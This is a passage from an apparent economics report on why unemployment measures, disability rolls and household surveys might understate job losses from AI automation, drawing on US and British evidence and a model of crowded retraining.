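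Hornstein, Kudlyak and Lange designed the index to measure slack, the unused labor that employers could readily hire. For that purpose it makes sense to give a retired miner a small weight. But the weighting is backwards for measuring how far the economy still depends on human work, because a person whom no employer is ever likely to hire again adds almost nothing to the index.

If statisticians recalculated the weights every month, the index could fall when jobs became harder to get. Suppose the monthly job-finding rate of people outside the labor force falls by half, while the rate for the unemployed stays the same. With recalculated weights, the two-group index would fall from 9.5 to 6.0 percent, and the labor market would seem to have improved. If job finding fell by half for both groups, their relative weights would stay the same, and the index wouldn't move until more people were out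 of work. Hornstein, Kudlyak and Lange avoid the false improvement by fixing the weights at historical averages. But each group has its own fixed weight, so someone who goes from short-term to long-term unemployment and then stops wanting a job still counts for less at each step.

### What happens after a lasting job loss

Suppose that a million of the Americans who had jobs in October 2026 lose them for good. At first they all search. Then they stop, and give a job-market reason. After another year they still have no work and haven't searched again. If nobody else's situation changes, the measures would be, in percent:

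| Measure | October 2026 | All searching | Stopped less than a year ago | Stopped more than a year ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-3 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| U-4 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| U-5 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| U-6 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Two-group index with fixed weights | 9.5 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

U-4 to U-6 show the loss for about an extra year, then return almost exactly to their starting levels, although a million people are still without work. Comparing October 2026 with a month two years later would show hardly any change in them. The index would still reflect the loss, but by less than a tenth of a point. The employment-population ratio would be 59.0 percent at all three stages, down from 59.3.

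Many people would drop out of the broader measures sooner, because they would stop saying that they want a job. In Castillo's data, 42 percent of the people who were outside the labor force but wanted a job in 1994 were still outside it in 1995 and no longer wanted one. Some of them had presumably retired, gone back to school or had children. Others may have stopped wanting a job because they didn't expect to find one. If a man who has been turned down for two years now honestly says he is fine without a job, his answer removes him from LU3 as well as U-5.

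The Levitan Commission's objection still has some force, because statisticians who ignored what people say they want would have to count contented early retirees alongside displaced workers. Relying on what people say they want makes hardly any difference in ordinary recessions, because the broader measures rise and fall with the official rate, but it matters a great deal if the loss of work is slow and people have time to get used to it.

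### South Korea's "resting" category

South Korea's statistical office runs a monthly survey that asks people outside the labor force what they were mainly doing, and one of the answers is that they were resting (*swieosseum*). This category is for people who aren't studying, ill, keeping house, caring for children or preparing for a job. They don't have to want work or to have looked for it, so the category includes people who have withdrawn from the labor force and whom the American measures exclude.

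In July 2024 about 443,000 Koreans aged 15 to 29 were resting, the most for any July and roughly one in twenty of the age group. About three-quarters of them said they had not wanted to work, and U-5 and LU3 would both leave those people out. The country's overall unemployment rate was below 3 percent. The number of young people resting passed half a million for the first time in February 2025.

These figures show that a survey can count withdrawal as it happens by adding one question, but they don't show why people withdraw. Korean officials and economists have mostly blamed a shortage of jobs that young people consider decent, and employers' preference for experienced applicants. Some of the young people counted are taking a few months off between jobs. The count also depends on how people describe their days, and some may be embarrassed to say they are "resting". A graduate who has given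 up but says he is preparing for an exam is in a different category, and so is a displaced worker who goes on disability benefits and says he is ill.

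## Where have displaced workers gone, and how many might leave the labor force?

Large numbers of displaced workers have moved onto disability benefits before. From the late 1970s onward, American workers without a high school diploma, British coal miners and people in US towns that competed with Chinese factories lost work that did not come back. Economists' studies of where they went show which statistics changed after a lasting loss of work and which barely moved, though the studies can't predict what AI will do.

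### Disability insurance in the United States

Social Security Disability Insurance pays a monthly benefit and provides health insurance to people who have a work history and whose health prevents "substantial gainful activity". In 1999, earnings above $500 a month automatically disqualified an applicant. The program therefore attracts few people who have jobs, but it can be the best option for someone who has just lost one. Autor and Duggan, in *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003), call such people "conditional applicants" and estimate how much the program's growth reduced the number of them counted as unemployed.

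Two changes made applying for disability benefits more attractive. The first was that Congress loosened the eligibility rules in 1984, after the Social Security Administration had ended the benefits of more than 380,000 people in three years and caused a public outcry. The new rules gave more weight to pain, mental illness and the opinion of the applicant's own doctor. The second change was unintended and came from the benefit formula, which follows average wages. Low earners' pay was falling behind the average, so their benefits rose relative to their pay. For a man aged 55 to 61 near the bottom of the earnings distribution, the benefit rose from 52 percent of current earnings in 1979 to 74 percent in 1999. By 2001, 5.3 million people received disability benefits, or 3.7 percent of adults aged 25 to 64.

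Job prospects for people with little schooling were worsening over the same years, so Autor and Duggan had to separate the program's effect from that of a bad job market. They compared states, because the national benefit formula replaces a larger share of low wages. In 1978, benefits would have replaced 18 percent of the typical employed man's earnings in Alaska and 38 percent in South Carolina. If the program draws people out of the labor force, participation should have risen most in low-wage states when the program was tightened and fallen most there when it was loosened. Participation followed this pattern among people who had not finished high school but not among the better educated.

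They then looked at what happens when jobs disappear. They predicted each state's job losses from its mix of industries and the national growth of those industries, so the measure doesn't depend on how eager local people are to work. Between 1978 and 1984, each one-point drop in the employment-population ratio of high school dropouts caused by such losses added 0.54 points to the share who were unemployed and 0.46 points to the share outside the labor force. Between 1984 and 1998, nearly all of the drop went to the share outside the labor force.

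The effect on the national unemployment rate follows from four numbers. Between 1984 and 1998, the industries that employed the typical dropout shrank by 8.53 points relative to total employment. After the reform, an extra 0.34 of each lost point went outside the labor force. Dropouts made up 12.1 percent of adults aged 25 to 64, and 80.3 percent of all adults that age were in the labor force. So the missing unemployment in 1998 was

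8.53 × 0.34 × 0.121 ÷ 0.803 = 0.44 percentage points

The actual rate for that age group was 3.4 percent. (An earlier version by Autor and Duggan (2001), in *The Rise in Disability Recipiency and the Decline in Unemployment*, had put the effect at two-thirds of a point.)

The estimate is imprecise. The 0.34 has a standard error of 0.16, so sampling error alone allows anything from nearly zero to about 0.8 points. The calculation also assumes that the extra people outside the labor force would otherwise have been looking for work, but some might have found it. And because the analysis compares states rather than following individuals, the people outside the labor force include some who hadn't lost a job but would have returned to work in better times. Autor and Duggan tested falling wages, health, immigration, imprisonment and unemployment benefits as alternative explanations. Falling wages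 mattered, but the program's effect remained.

This was hard to see in national participation rates because women's participation rose at every education level over those years. The loss appeared in participation among high school dropouts and in disability applications, which became two to three times as responsive to a given loss of jobs.

### Britain's coalfields

The British coal industry shed more than 90 percent of its workforce during the 1980s and early 1990s. In 1981, more than a fifth of employed men in the coalfields worked in energy, mostly in mining. Yet Beatty and Fothergill (1996), in *Labour Market Adjustment in Areas of Chronic Industrial Decline*, found that registered unemployment there had not risen.

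Their method is a kind of bookkeeping. If an area loses jobs, or if more young people reach working age than old people leave it, the difference has to go somewhere:

jobs lost + growth of the local workforce = people moving away + extra commuting to other areas + new jobs in other industries + rise in unemployment + rise in people outside the labor force

Beatty and Fothergill filled in most of the entries from census data. Many men had moved away, and many others had left the labor force and described themselves as permanently sick. A follow-up paper, *Geographical Variation in the Labour-Market Adjustment Process* (Beatty, Fothergill and Lawless, 1997), compared the coalfields with one another. The effect of job loss on recorded unemployment hardly varied between them, but the other entries varied widely, so comparing unemployment alone would have made the coalfields look much more alike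 than they were.

The accounts show where people went but not how many of the sick would have worked if there had been jobs. In *The Real Level of Unemployment 2022*, Beatty, Fothergill and colleagues (2022) estimate that number for every district of Great Britain. They start with the share of working-age adults on incapacity benefits (payments to people kept out of work by illness or disability) in a group of prosperous southern English counties, where they consider that nearly everyone who could work has a job. They scale that share by how each district's age-adjusted death rate compares with the rate in those counties, and count claimants above this benchmark as hidden unemployed. If the southern share is 4 percent and a district's death rate is 20 percent higher than in those counties, the benchmark is 4.8 percent. If 10 percent of the district's working-age adults are on incapacity benefits,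 the hidden unemployed are 5.2 percent of those adults.

This measure puts the hidden unemployed in early 2022 at 790,000 of the 2.57 million incapacity claimants. Adding the 1.55 million people claiming unemployment benefits brings the total to 2.34 million, compared with 1.31 million unemployed in the official survey. By this measure, more than half of unemployment is hidden in Wales and about a fifth in South East England. In Neath Port Talbot, a former mining and steel district, 12.5 percent of working-age adults were on incapacity benefits and hidden unemployment was about 7 percent.

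For a slow loss of work, the most telling finding is that the incapacity rolls stayed high after nearly all the miners and steelworkers who first swelled them had reached pension age. Beatty and colleagues attribute this to younger people with health problems, women as well as men, who replaced them as the last to be hired. Many of these younger people can never have lost a mining job. *State of the Coalfields 2024* reports that one in six working-age adults in the former coalfields was still on an out-of-work benefit in 2024, although recorded unemployment was low. The employment rate did reflect the gap, at three percentage points below the national average.

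### American areas that competed with Chinese imports

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied a third lasting loss of work in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, and measured how exposed each was to the growth of Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. Zones that made furniture and toys were highly exposed, unlike zones that made aircraft. American imports also rise when American demand is strong, so they used the growth of Chinese sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the import growth that came from China's own expansion.

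Their estimates show what happens to a zone's working-age population when imports rise by $1,000 per worker over a decade:

| Share of people aged 16 to 64 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Employed in manufacturing | −0.60 |
| Employed elsewhere | −0.18 |
| Unemployed | +0.22 |
| Outside the labor force | +0.55 |

About 70 percent of the fall in employment therefore ended up outside the labor force. The unemployment rate also rose, but it reflected only the smaller part of the loss. In a zone where 70 percent of people worked and 5 percent were unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise from 6.7 to 7.0 percent while the employment-population ratio fell by nearly 0.8 percentage points.

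Some of these people also began receiving disability insurance. The share of working-age adults receiving it rose by 0.08 percentage points, about a tenth of the fall in employment, so a count of recipients would have missed most of the people outside the labor force. Few people seem to have moved away.

The design compares more exposed zones with less exposed ones, so it can't show an effect that reached all of them equally, such as cheaper goods or jobs that moved from one zone to another. This limitation matters for national statistics. The design's strength is that it counts everyone of working age who lives in a zone, including young people whom the furniture factory never hired.

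### Are people on disability benefits unemployed?

Beatty and colleagues say repeatedly that the hidden unemployed are not cheating. Their illnesses are real, their benefit claims are legitimate, and most have given up looking for work, so they are not unemployed under the international definition. Beatty and colleagues argue only that these people would have had jobs in a fully employed economy. That argument concerns a situation nobody has observed, and it is open to several objections.

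One weakness of the method is that it uses death rates as a proxy for disability. Anxiety and depression keep many people from working but kill relatively few. If these conditions are more common in old industrial towns than the death rates imply, the benchmark is too low and some people counted as "hidden unemployed" are actually ill. Healthy people are also more likely to move south for work, which raises the share of sick people among those who stay. The method can also err in the other direction. Long spells without work damage health and may shorten lives, so a mining town's high death rate may be partly a result of the lost jobs. Adjusting for that death rate then excludes some of the people the method was meant to find.

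American economists have tried to answer a similar question by studying people rejected by the disability program. John Bound reported in 1989 that fewer than half of rejected male applicants went back to work. Because these men were healthier on average than those who were accepted, this suggests that at most half of recipients would be working without the program. Donald Parsons objected that many rejected applicants appeal and that taking a job in the meantime would ruin their case, so their low employment is weak evidence that they couldn't work. The British estimate, which classes about 30 percent of claimants as hidden unemployed, is well below Bound's limit. In 2023 the think tank Centre for Cities proposed counting everyone outside the labor force because of sickness, which is much harder to defend.

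Researchers disagree more deeply about what pushes people onto the benefits. Autor and Duggan find that easier and more generous benefits drew people out of the labor force. Beatty and colleagues reply that in Britain the real value of benefits did not rise while the number of claimants was surging, and that claims were concentrated in places that had lost jobs. It probably usually takes both a lost job and a benefit that makes further searching look pointless. The cause matters for economic relevance, because a man who could readily find work but prefers his benefit is not evidence that production can do without human work.

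Disability rolls are also an imperfect indicator because governments keep changing the rules. Britain raised the state pension age for women from 60 to 66, so some older women who would previously have moved to a pension stayed on incapacity benefits, even without any change in the demand for workers. The American rolls peaked at nearly 9 million disabled workers in 2014 and fell for the following decade, partly because many recipients reached retirement age. Neither change alone is good evidence about displacement. Disability claims are most useful when they rise in the same places and groups where employment is falling.

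### The Displaced Worker Supplement

Every two years, usually in January, the US Current Population Survey includes the Displaced Worker Supplement, a set of questions about job loss and what happens afterward. Interviewers ask people aged 20 and over whether they lost or left a job in the previous three calendar years because the employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position or shift. Those who say yes answer questions about the lost job's industry, occupation and pay, how long they held it, whether they received unemployment benefits and whether they have worked since. The regular survey records whether they are now employed, unemployed or outside the labor force.

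This makes the supplement one of the few official sources that connect labor force exit with a particular lost job. The Bureau's unemployment measures all exclude a displaced typist who has stopped searching and no longer says she wants work, but the supplement can still count her.

The Displaced Worker Supplement covers only people who lost a job, so it misses a 23-year-old who has never been hired. If employers automated only by not replacing people who retire, it would record no displacement. It also leaves out people who quit because they expected layoffs, and most freelancers who stopped getting commissions, because the three qualifying reasons describe an employee's job. After three years, a lost job is no longer counted, even if the person never works again.

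Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, uses the January 2024 supplement to estimate how many displaced workers leave the labor force. Among 1,425 displaced workers aged 20 to 67, he counts people as having left if they are now outside the labor force and have either received unemployment benefits or done paid work since losing the job. He leaves out people who are still unemployed, since nobody knows yet how their search will end. The exit rates are 3.9 percent for people aged 20 to 34, 6.4 percent for those aged 35 to 54 and 18.3 percent for those aged 55 to 67. The average, weighted by the age mix of displaced workers, is 8.0 percent.

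That number could be too high or too low. The definition excludes a machine operator who lost his job, claimed no benefits and never worked or searched again, even though he clearly left the labor force. It also counts a woman as an exit if she found a new job, held it for a year and then retired. Levy Yeyati calls the figure a proxy because a single interview can't show whether someone has left for good.

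### A model of crowded retraining

Levy Yeyati asks what would happen to the 8 percent if the same amount of automation arrived faster. He answers with a model, which he applies to AI as a natural case.

It begins with an adoption curve. If a is the fraction of the eventual automation that has already taken place, then a grows according to

da/dt = κ × a × (1 − a)

Adoption is slow at first, fastest at the halfway point and slow again at the end. It takes 4.39 ÷ κ years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, where κ is the speed of adoption. That is 14.6 years on the slow path (κ = 0.30) and 4.4 years on the fast path (κ = 1). On both paths, automation eventually replaces 35 percent of labor tasks. A tenth of this has already happened at the start, so 31.5 percent of the workforce still has to move. Displacement peaks at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year on the slow path and 8.75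 percent on the fast path.

Displaced workers then join a queue for what the model calls adjustment: retraining, getting credentials, searching and being placed in new work. The system can handle only so many people at a time. If U is the number of people in the queue and Z is the most the system can handle in a year, the number who complete adjustment each year is

M = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U ÷ Z))

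The 1.26 is the rate at which people would finish if there were no crowding, equivalent to an average of about nine and a half months. In the main scenario, Z is 2.625 percent of the workforce a year, exactly the peak of displacement on the slow path. A few values show how the queue builds up:

| People in the queue, percent of workforce | People finishing in a year, percent of workforce | Average wait if the queue stays that long and nobody gives up |
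|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 years |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.8 years |

Doubling the queue from 5 to 10 percent adds almost nothing to the number who finish, so nearly the whole increase turns into waiting.

While people wait, they occasionally get chances to leave the labor force, for instance through disability insurance or early retirement. A worker takes such a chance if it is worth more to her than staying in the queue. The value of staying depends on how long she expects to wait and what she will earn afterwards. Faster adoption lowers that value because it lengthens the queue and because retrained workers enter the receiving industries in a rush, which lowers wages there for a while.

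A longer wait gives people more time to leave, so more of them do, even if nobody's attitude changes. If people in the queue left at a steady 5 percent a year, about 5 percent of them would leave before finishing when 1 percent of the workforce is waiting, and about 16 percent would when 10 percent is waiting. The falling value of staying adds to this effect. In the full model, the share of displaced workers who leave for good rises from 8.0 percent on the slow path to 26.0 percent on the fast one.

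The first of those two shares is an input. Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings so that the slow path would reproduce the 8 percent from the supplement, and only the 26 percent is a result. Its basis is mixed:

| Ingredient | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share leaving on the slow path | 8.0 percent | matched to the January 2024 supplement |
| Sensitivity of leaving to the value of staying | a 10-week benefit extension lowers the monthly exit rate by half a point | matched to evidence on unemployment benefits, assuming that a quarter of the response is lasting |
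| Rate of finishing without crowding | 1.26 a year | records of a federal training program |
| Eventual automation | 35 percent of labor tasks | assumed |
| Capacity | 2.625 percent of the workforce a year | assumed |
| How crowding slows people down | the formula for M | assumed |

Capacity is the most important assumption. If it is half as large, 24.4 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force on the slow path and 45.3 percent on the fast one. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that nobody has measured capacity. Today, 2.625 percent of employed Americans is about 4.3 million people a year. The federal program whose records he uses trained about 37,000 dislocated workers in its 2024 program year, but most people who lose a job find another without it, so that number is a poor guide to the total.

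The model's assumption about how readily workers leave is also somewhat doubtful. In the model, if the value of staying falls from 10.2 to 9.7 years of average pay, the share of workers who leave when given the chance jumps from 24 to 77 percent. The evidence for this comes from people who had been unemployed for at least six months between 2007 and 2011, and from a benefit extension worth roughly four weeks' pay. We can only guess whether people would respond as sharply to a change six times that size in a labor market that AI was transforming.

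The direction of the result seems much more reliable than its size. If the next job has limited openings and more people arrive at once, they will wait longer, and some will give up. But the model includes no young people, only workers who start with a job and lose it, so people who never enter the labor force would add to its figures.

### What the two shares would do to the statistics

For every million displaced people, 80,000 leave the labor force at the slow speed and 260,000 at the fast one. The others eventually find work. Starting from the October 2026 counts, a million displacements would leave the unemployment rate at 4.1 percent in both cases once the number of unemployed people returned to its starting level. The employment-population ratio would fall by 0.03 percentage points in the slow case and 0.09 in the fast one, too little for anybody to notice.

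The model's own scale is far larger. If 31.5 percent of the 163.6 million employed Americans had to move, 51.5 million people would lose their jobs. Once the transition was over, and if the adult population had not changed, the figures would be:

| | October 2026 | 8 percent leave | 26 percent leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have left | | 4.1 million | 13.4 million |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1 percent | 4.2 percent | 4.5 percent |
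| Unemployment rate if they had all kept searching | 4.1 percent | 6.6 percent | 12.0 percent |
| Participation rate | 61.9 percent | 60.4 percent | 57.1 percent |
| Employment-population ratio | 59.3 percent | 57.9 percent | 54.5 percent |

In the fast transition, 9.3 million more people leave the labor force than in the slow one, but the official unemployment rate differs by a quarter of a point. The rate rises slightly in both cases because the labor force is smaller.

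During the transition, the unemployment rate could rise enough to show the displacement without a subtler indicator. On the fast path, 28 percent of the workforce has lost their jobs by the time adoption reaches 90 percent. In those 4.4 years, the system can have placed at most 11.5 percent of the workforce, and at most 8.2 percent can have left for good. At least 8.3 percent, or 13.5 million people, would still be in the queue. If all of them were applying for jobs, the unemployment rate would be 13 percent or more.

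But the queue is partly for retraining. If all 13.5 million people in it were studying full time and not applying for jobs, they would be outside the labor force, like the programmer on her course. With another 13.4 million having already left the labor force permanently, the unemployment rate would be 4.9 percent. The employment-population ratio would be 49.6 percent whether the people in the queue were looking for work or studying.

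## Who is missing from the surveys altogether?

The employment-population ratio falls when people lose work, whatever they do afterward, but only if the survey still represents them. The US household survey excludes prisoners and nursing-home residents. It is meant to cover other people but misses them because the Census Bureau doesn't have their address or nobody in their household mentions them. Still others live at an address the Bureau selects but don't answer. Any of these gaps could hide a loss of work, but they differ in how much they could hide and whether statisticians can correct for them.

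### Prisons and nursing homes

The 2020 census counted 3.8 million people in institutions. According to the Census Bureau's *Source of the Data and Accuracy of the Estimates*, a technical statement on the October 2024 household survey, 98 percent of them were in correctional institutions or nursing homes. Adding the same number of people to the October 2026 figures, and counting them all as jobless, would lower the employment-population ratio from 59.3 percent to 58.5 percent. This modest difference hardly affects changes in the ratio over time as long as the number of people in institutions stays about the same.

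Bruce Western and Katherine Beckett argued in 1999 that the growth of American prisons had made US unemployment look lower than it was. Imprisonment lowered measured unemployment at first by removing working-age men from the count, but it later raised unemployment because men with a criminal record found it harder to get hired.

Western, in *Incarceration and Invisible Inequality*, measures how much joblessness the household survey misses by leaving out prison and jail inmates. Among Black men aged 22 to 30 who had not gone to college, the survey's jobless rate in 2000 was 29.9 percent. Including inmates raises it to 42.1 percent.

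The difference is larger still for men who hadn't finished high school. Pettit, in *Invisible Men*, estimates that 37.2 percent of Black men aged 20 to 34 without a high school diploma were in prison or jail in 2008, compared with 10.6 percent in 1980. Surveys that left inmates out showed 41.9 percent of young Black men without a diploma in work. Pettit told the Russell Sage Foundation that the rate for all of them, inmates included, was 26.3 percent. The second number follows from the first:

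41.9 × (1 − 0.372) = 26.3

Suppose the survey had also shown 41.9 percent in 1980. The rate including inmates would have been 37.5 percent that year, and it would have fallen by 11 points over the next 28 years while the survey's figure stayed the same.

Policing and sentencing drove much of the growth in imprisonment, so these numbers are weak evidence about whether employers needed the men's work. But they show that an exclusion with little effect on national figures can hide a collapse in one group. Average pay can also be distorted by a composition effect, because people who are jobless or in prison drop out of the average. Western calculates that accounting for the many men with little education who were missing for these reasons would have about doubled the measured racial inequality in hourly wages in 1999.

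### People whom the survey should cover but doesn't

Coverage error occurs when people who should be in a survey have no chance, or too small a chance, of being included. In the household survey, this happens because the address list is missing some homes and because interviewers don't learn about everyone in the homes they reach. For example, the person who answers may not think to mention a cousin who has been sleeping on the sofa since he lost his apartment.

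Statisticians measure the shortfall with the coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = population estimated from the sample, before adjustment to the population controls ÷ population control

The Census Bureau's *Coverage Ratios* (2023) gives the example of a ratio of 0.95 for men in their fifties. It means that the sample implies 95 percent as many such men as the updated census figures do. The technical statement for October 2024 has these ratios:

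| Age | All men | All women | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Hispanic men | Hispanic women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 20–24 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 25–34 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 35–44 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
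| 45–54 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 55–64 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 65 and over | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Among people aged 15 and over, the ratio is 0.76 for Black men and 0.95 for white men. The sample misses about a third of Black men aged 25 to 44 and finds too many people over 65. It also misses 18 percent of all people aged 20 to 24, which matters for non-entry because many people look for their first job at that age.

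Statisticians correct the totals by changing the weights. Each Black man aged 25 to 34 who answers gets about one and a half times (1 ÷ 0.67) the weight he would otherwise have, so two respondents stand in for three men. This raises the estimated number of young Black men to match the population control, but it doesn't show whether the missing men have jobs. The Census Bureau acknowledges that bias can remain if the people it misses differ from those it interviews in ways other than age, race, sex, Hispanic origin and state.

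The population controls, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised in January 2026, can also be wrong because they depend partly on short-term projections of migration.

### Households that don't answer

In March 2019, 82 percent of the American households sampled for the Current Population Survey (CPS) answered it. By March 2024 the response rate had fallen to 67 percent, according to the Census Bureau (2024), and in November 2025 it was 64 percent, which the think tank Brookings describes as the lowest in recent history. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPS Response Rates* lists privacy concerns, difficulty contacting people and people being unavailable as the main reasons. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer online from 2027, though a lack of funding may delay this.

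Britain's equivalent, the Labour Force Survey, has a much lower response rate. It fell from 47.6 percent in the summer of 2013 to as little as 14.6 percent a decade later, according to *The UK’s flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable* (Thomas, 2026), an article for the payroll company Deel. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the survey, gives a rate of 25.5 percent for January to March 2026. Interviewers could not reach 13 percent of eligible households in person or by phone, but 42 percent refused outright.

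A low response rate makes the estimates less precise, but it doesn't necessarily push them in one direction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes on its page on response rates that these rates are not closely related to bias. What matters is how different the missing people are:

bias = share who don't answer × (rate among respondents − rate among nonrespondents)

Suppose 65 percent of adults answer a survey, and 62 percent of those who answer have jobs, compared with 54 percent of those who don't. The true employment rate is 0.65 × 62 + 0.35 × 54 = 59.2 percent. The survey shows 62 percent, so it overstates employment by 2.8 points.

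Now suppose that employment among the nonrespondents falls from 54 to 44 percent. True employment drops by 3.5 points to 55.7 percent. In a country the size of the United States, that drop is almost 10 million people. The survey still shows 62 percent, and the response rate hasn't changed.

Nonresponse can also make employment appear to change when it hasn't. If the overall employment rate is constant and respondents' rate stays 8 points above nonrespondents', a fall in the response rate from 82 to 64 percent raises the survey's employment rate by 1.4 points.

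The hidden loss of 3.5 points depends on a strong assumption, which is that everyone who lost work was already not answering. If people answer until they lose their jobs and then stop, the survey still shows part of the loss. Say that 60 percent of adults have jobs and that 4 percent of all adults then lose them, so that true employment falls to 56 percent:

| How often the people who lost jobs answer, compared with everyone else | Employment-population ratio in the survey |
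|---|---|
| Equally often | 56.0 percent |
| Half as often | 57.1 percent |
| Never | 58.3 percent |

Even if all the laid-off workers vanish from the survey, the ratio falls by 1.7 points, because there are fewer employed respondents and the same number who were already without a job. A large wave of layoffs across the whole population is therefore very unlikely to go completely undetected. A drop in the number of young people starting work could more easily be missed, since the survey already covers young people poorly and many of them may never have answered it.

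### When weighting repairs the error

Survey weights can remove the bias if people who answer are like people who don't *within each group that the weights distinguish*. Take a town of 1,000 adults, half of them under 50, where younger people answer less often:

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Respondents | 250 | 400 | 650 |
| Respondents with jobs | 200 | 160 | 360 |
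| Weight of each respondent | 2 | 1.25 | |
| Estimated number with jobs | 400 | 200 | 600 |

Without weights, the employment estimate would be 360 ÷ 650, or 55.4 percent, because the survey has too few young people. Weighting raises it to 60 percent, which is exactly right if nonrespondents in each age group are employed at the same rate as respondents (80 percent for the young).

But if only 60 percent of the young nonrespondents have jobs, true employment is 55 percent and the weighted estimate is 5 points too high. The unweighted figure would have been closer, but only because the shortage of young people and the shortage of jobless people happened to cancel out. Age weights can correct only the shortage of young people. The US weights have the same limitation, since they don't distinguish a displaced claims clerk from an employed neighbor of the same age, sex and race.

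GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), from the audit agency of the US Congress, cites studies by agency staff that found lower response rates had limited effects on the accuracy of the American household survey. But the Census Bureau's own research on the survey's annual supplement has found that nonresponse biased its estimates of income and poverty. A sample can be about right on one subject and wrong on another, so an accurate overall employment rate doesn't guarantee accurate estimates about people who lost their jobs.

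### The collapse of the British survey

Britain's Labour Force Survey had data on about 44,000 people in July to September 2023, down from 84,000 at the end of 2019. After this drop, the Office for National Statistics suspended its publications based on the survey from October 2023 to February 2024, and from 2024 they were no longer accredited official statistics.

ONS then raised the payments to respondents, hired more interviewers and enlarged the sample. By early 2026 it had data on 80,000 people again, but much of the recovery came from approaching more households. A staffing error in May 2026 reduced the number of telephone interviews for several weeks. According to ONS's analysis, the error had little effect on the main rates and a small but noticeable effect on hours worked.

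A replacement survey that people answer mainly online is not ready. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) gives November 2027 as the planned date for the switch, if a further assessment in July goes well. Until then, ONS does not intend to seek accreditation again for the old survey's statistics.

About one in seven people in the data for early 2026 hadn't answered that quarter. When someone misses an interview, ONS can carry forward their answers from three months earlier. This keeps the sample larger but is a poor way to detect job loss, because someone who loses their job after one interview and misses the next is still recorded as employed.

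ONS has since tested its weights against payroll tax records, which employers file when they pay people. McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026), in *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, describe how researchers linked the survey to these records and recalculated the weights so that the number of employees matched, after allowing for differences in how the two sources define an employee.

The direction of the error changed over time. ONS found that the survey had too few employees in 2019, too many from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and too few again from 2022 to 2024. The new weights raise the employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points but make little difference throughout 2025.

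If 80 percent of people weren't answering, a gap of just one point between respondents and nonrespondents would produce that error. With the American response rate of 64 percent, the same gap would produce an error of less than 0.4 points.

In 2024, the people missing from the survey were *more* likely to have jobs than the weighted respondents, so the official figures overstated the number of people outside the labor force. McKeown and Ayoubkhani think the post-pandemic rise in that number, which had worried British politicians and economists, may have been smaller than the survey suggested. They call the research a proof of concept, and payroll records can't correct the count of self-employed people. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that surveys with many missing people understate joblessness.

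Improvements to a survey can distort trends too. In October 2026, the survey showed 314,000 more British employees than a year earlier, while payroll records showed 92,000 fewer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026). The ONS thought better data collection had probably raised the survey's estimate of employment growth for a time.

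A month later, official unemployment fell to 4.6 percent, although the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits rose and payrolls lost 32,000 employees over the same three months. Curtis (2026), in *We don’t know how many people are unemployed*, complains that ministers get blamed for rises in unemployment and credited with falls that may not have happened. Anyone looking for an early effect of AI in those figures would have had to choose between a survey that showed employment growing and payroll data that showed it shrinking. The ONS recommends the payroll data for measuring changes in the number of employees.

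### Do people stop answering when they lose their jobs?

The American survey returns to the same households, so researchers can see what people reported before they went missing from it. In *Masking Real Unemployment*, Cai and Baker (2021) studied people under 55 from 2003 to 2019. After adjusting for age, sex, race, education and state, they found that people who were unemployed or outside the labor force one month were considerably more likely to be missing the next month than people with jobs.

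Cai and Baker then estimated what the missing people were doing, using their answers in other months, and applied the results to everyone whom the survey doesn't cover. Their adjusted figures differ from the official ones by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Group | Unemployment rate | Employment-population ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Black people | +2.6 | −1.6 |
| Hispanic people | +1.5 | −0.3 |
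| Black men aged 16 to 24 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| Black men aged 25 to 34 | +3.0 | −2.0 |

For the country as a whole, the survey understated unemployment but got employment right, because the people it missed were more likely than respondents to be looking for work but no less likely to have it. For young Black men, the survey also overstated employment. Cai and Baker estimate that it understated unemployment among Black men aged 16 to 34 by 3.3 percentage points. About 30 percent of these men were missing from the survey, so the bias formula implies that unemployment was 11 points higher among the missing men than among those who answered.

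These estimates rest on people who answered at least once. Only about a third of nonrespondents had given an earlier answer that Cai and Baker could use. The others had never taken part or had missed several months in a row, and Cai and Baker had to assume that these people resembled those who miss a single month. People who never respond could be quite different. Hie Joo Ahn and James Hamilton, who also studied skipped interviews, concluded in 2020 that the survey understates both unemployment and participation by about two percentage points, so the size of the correction depends heavily on the method.

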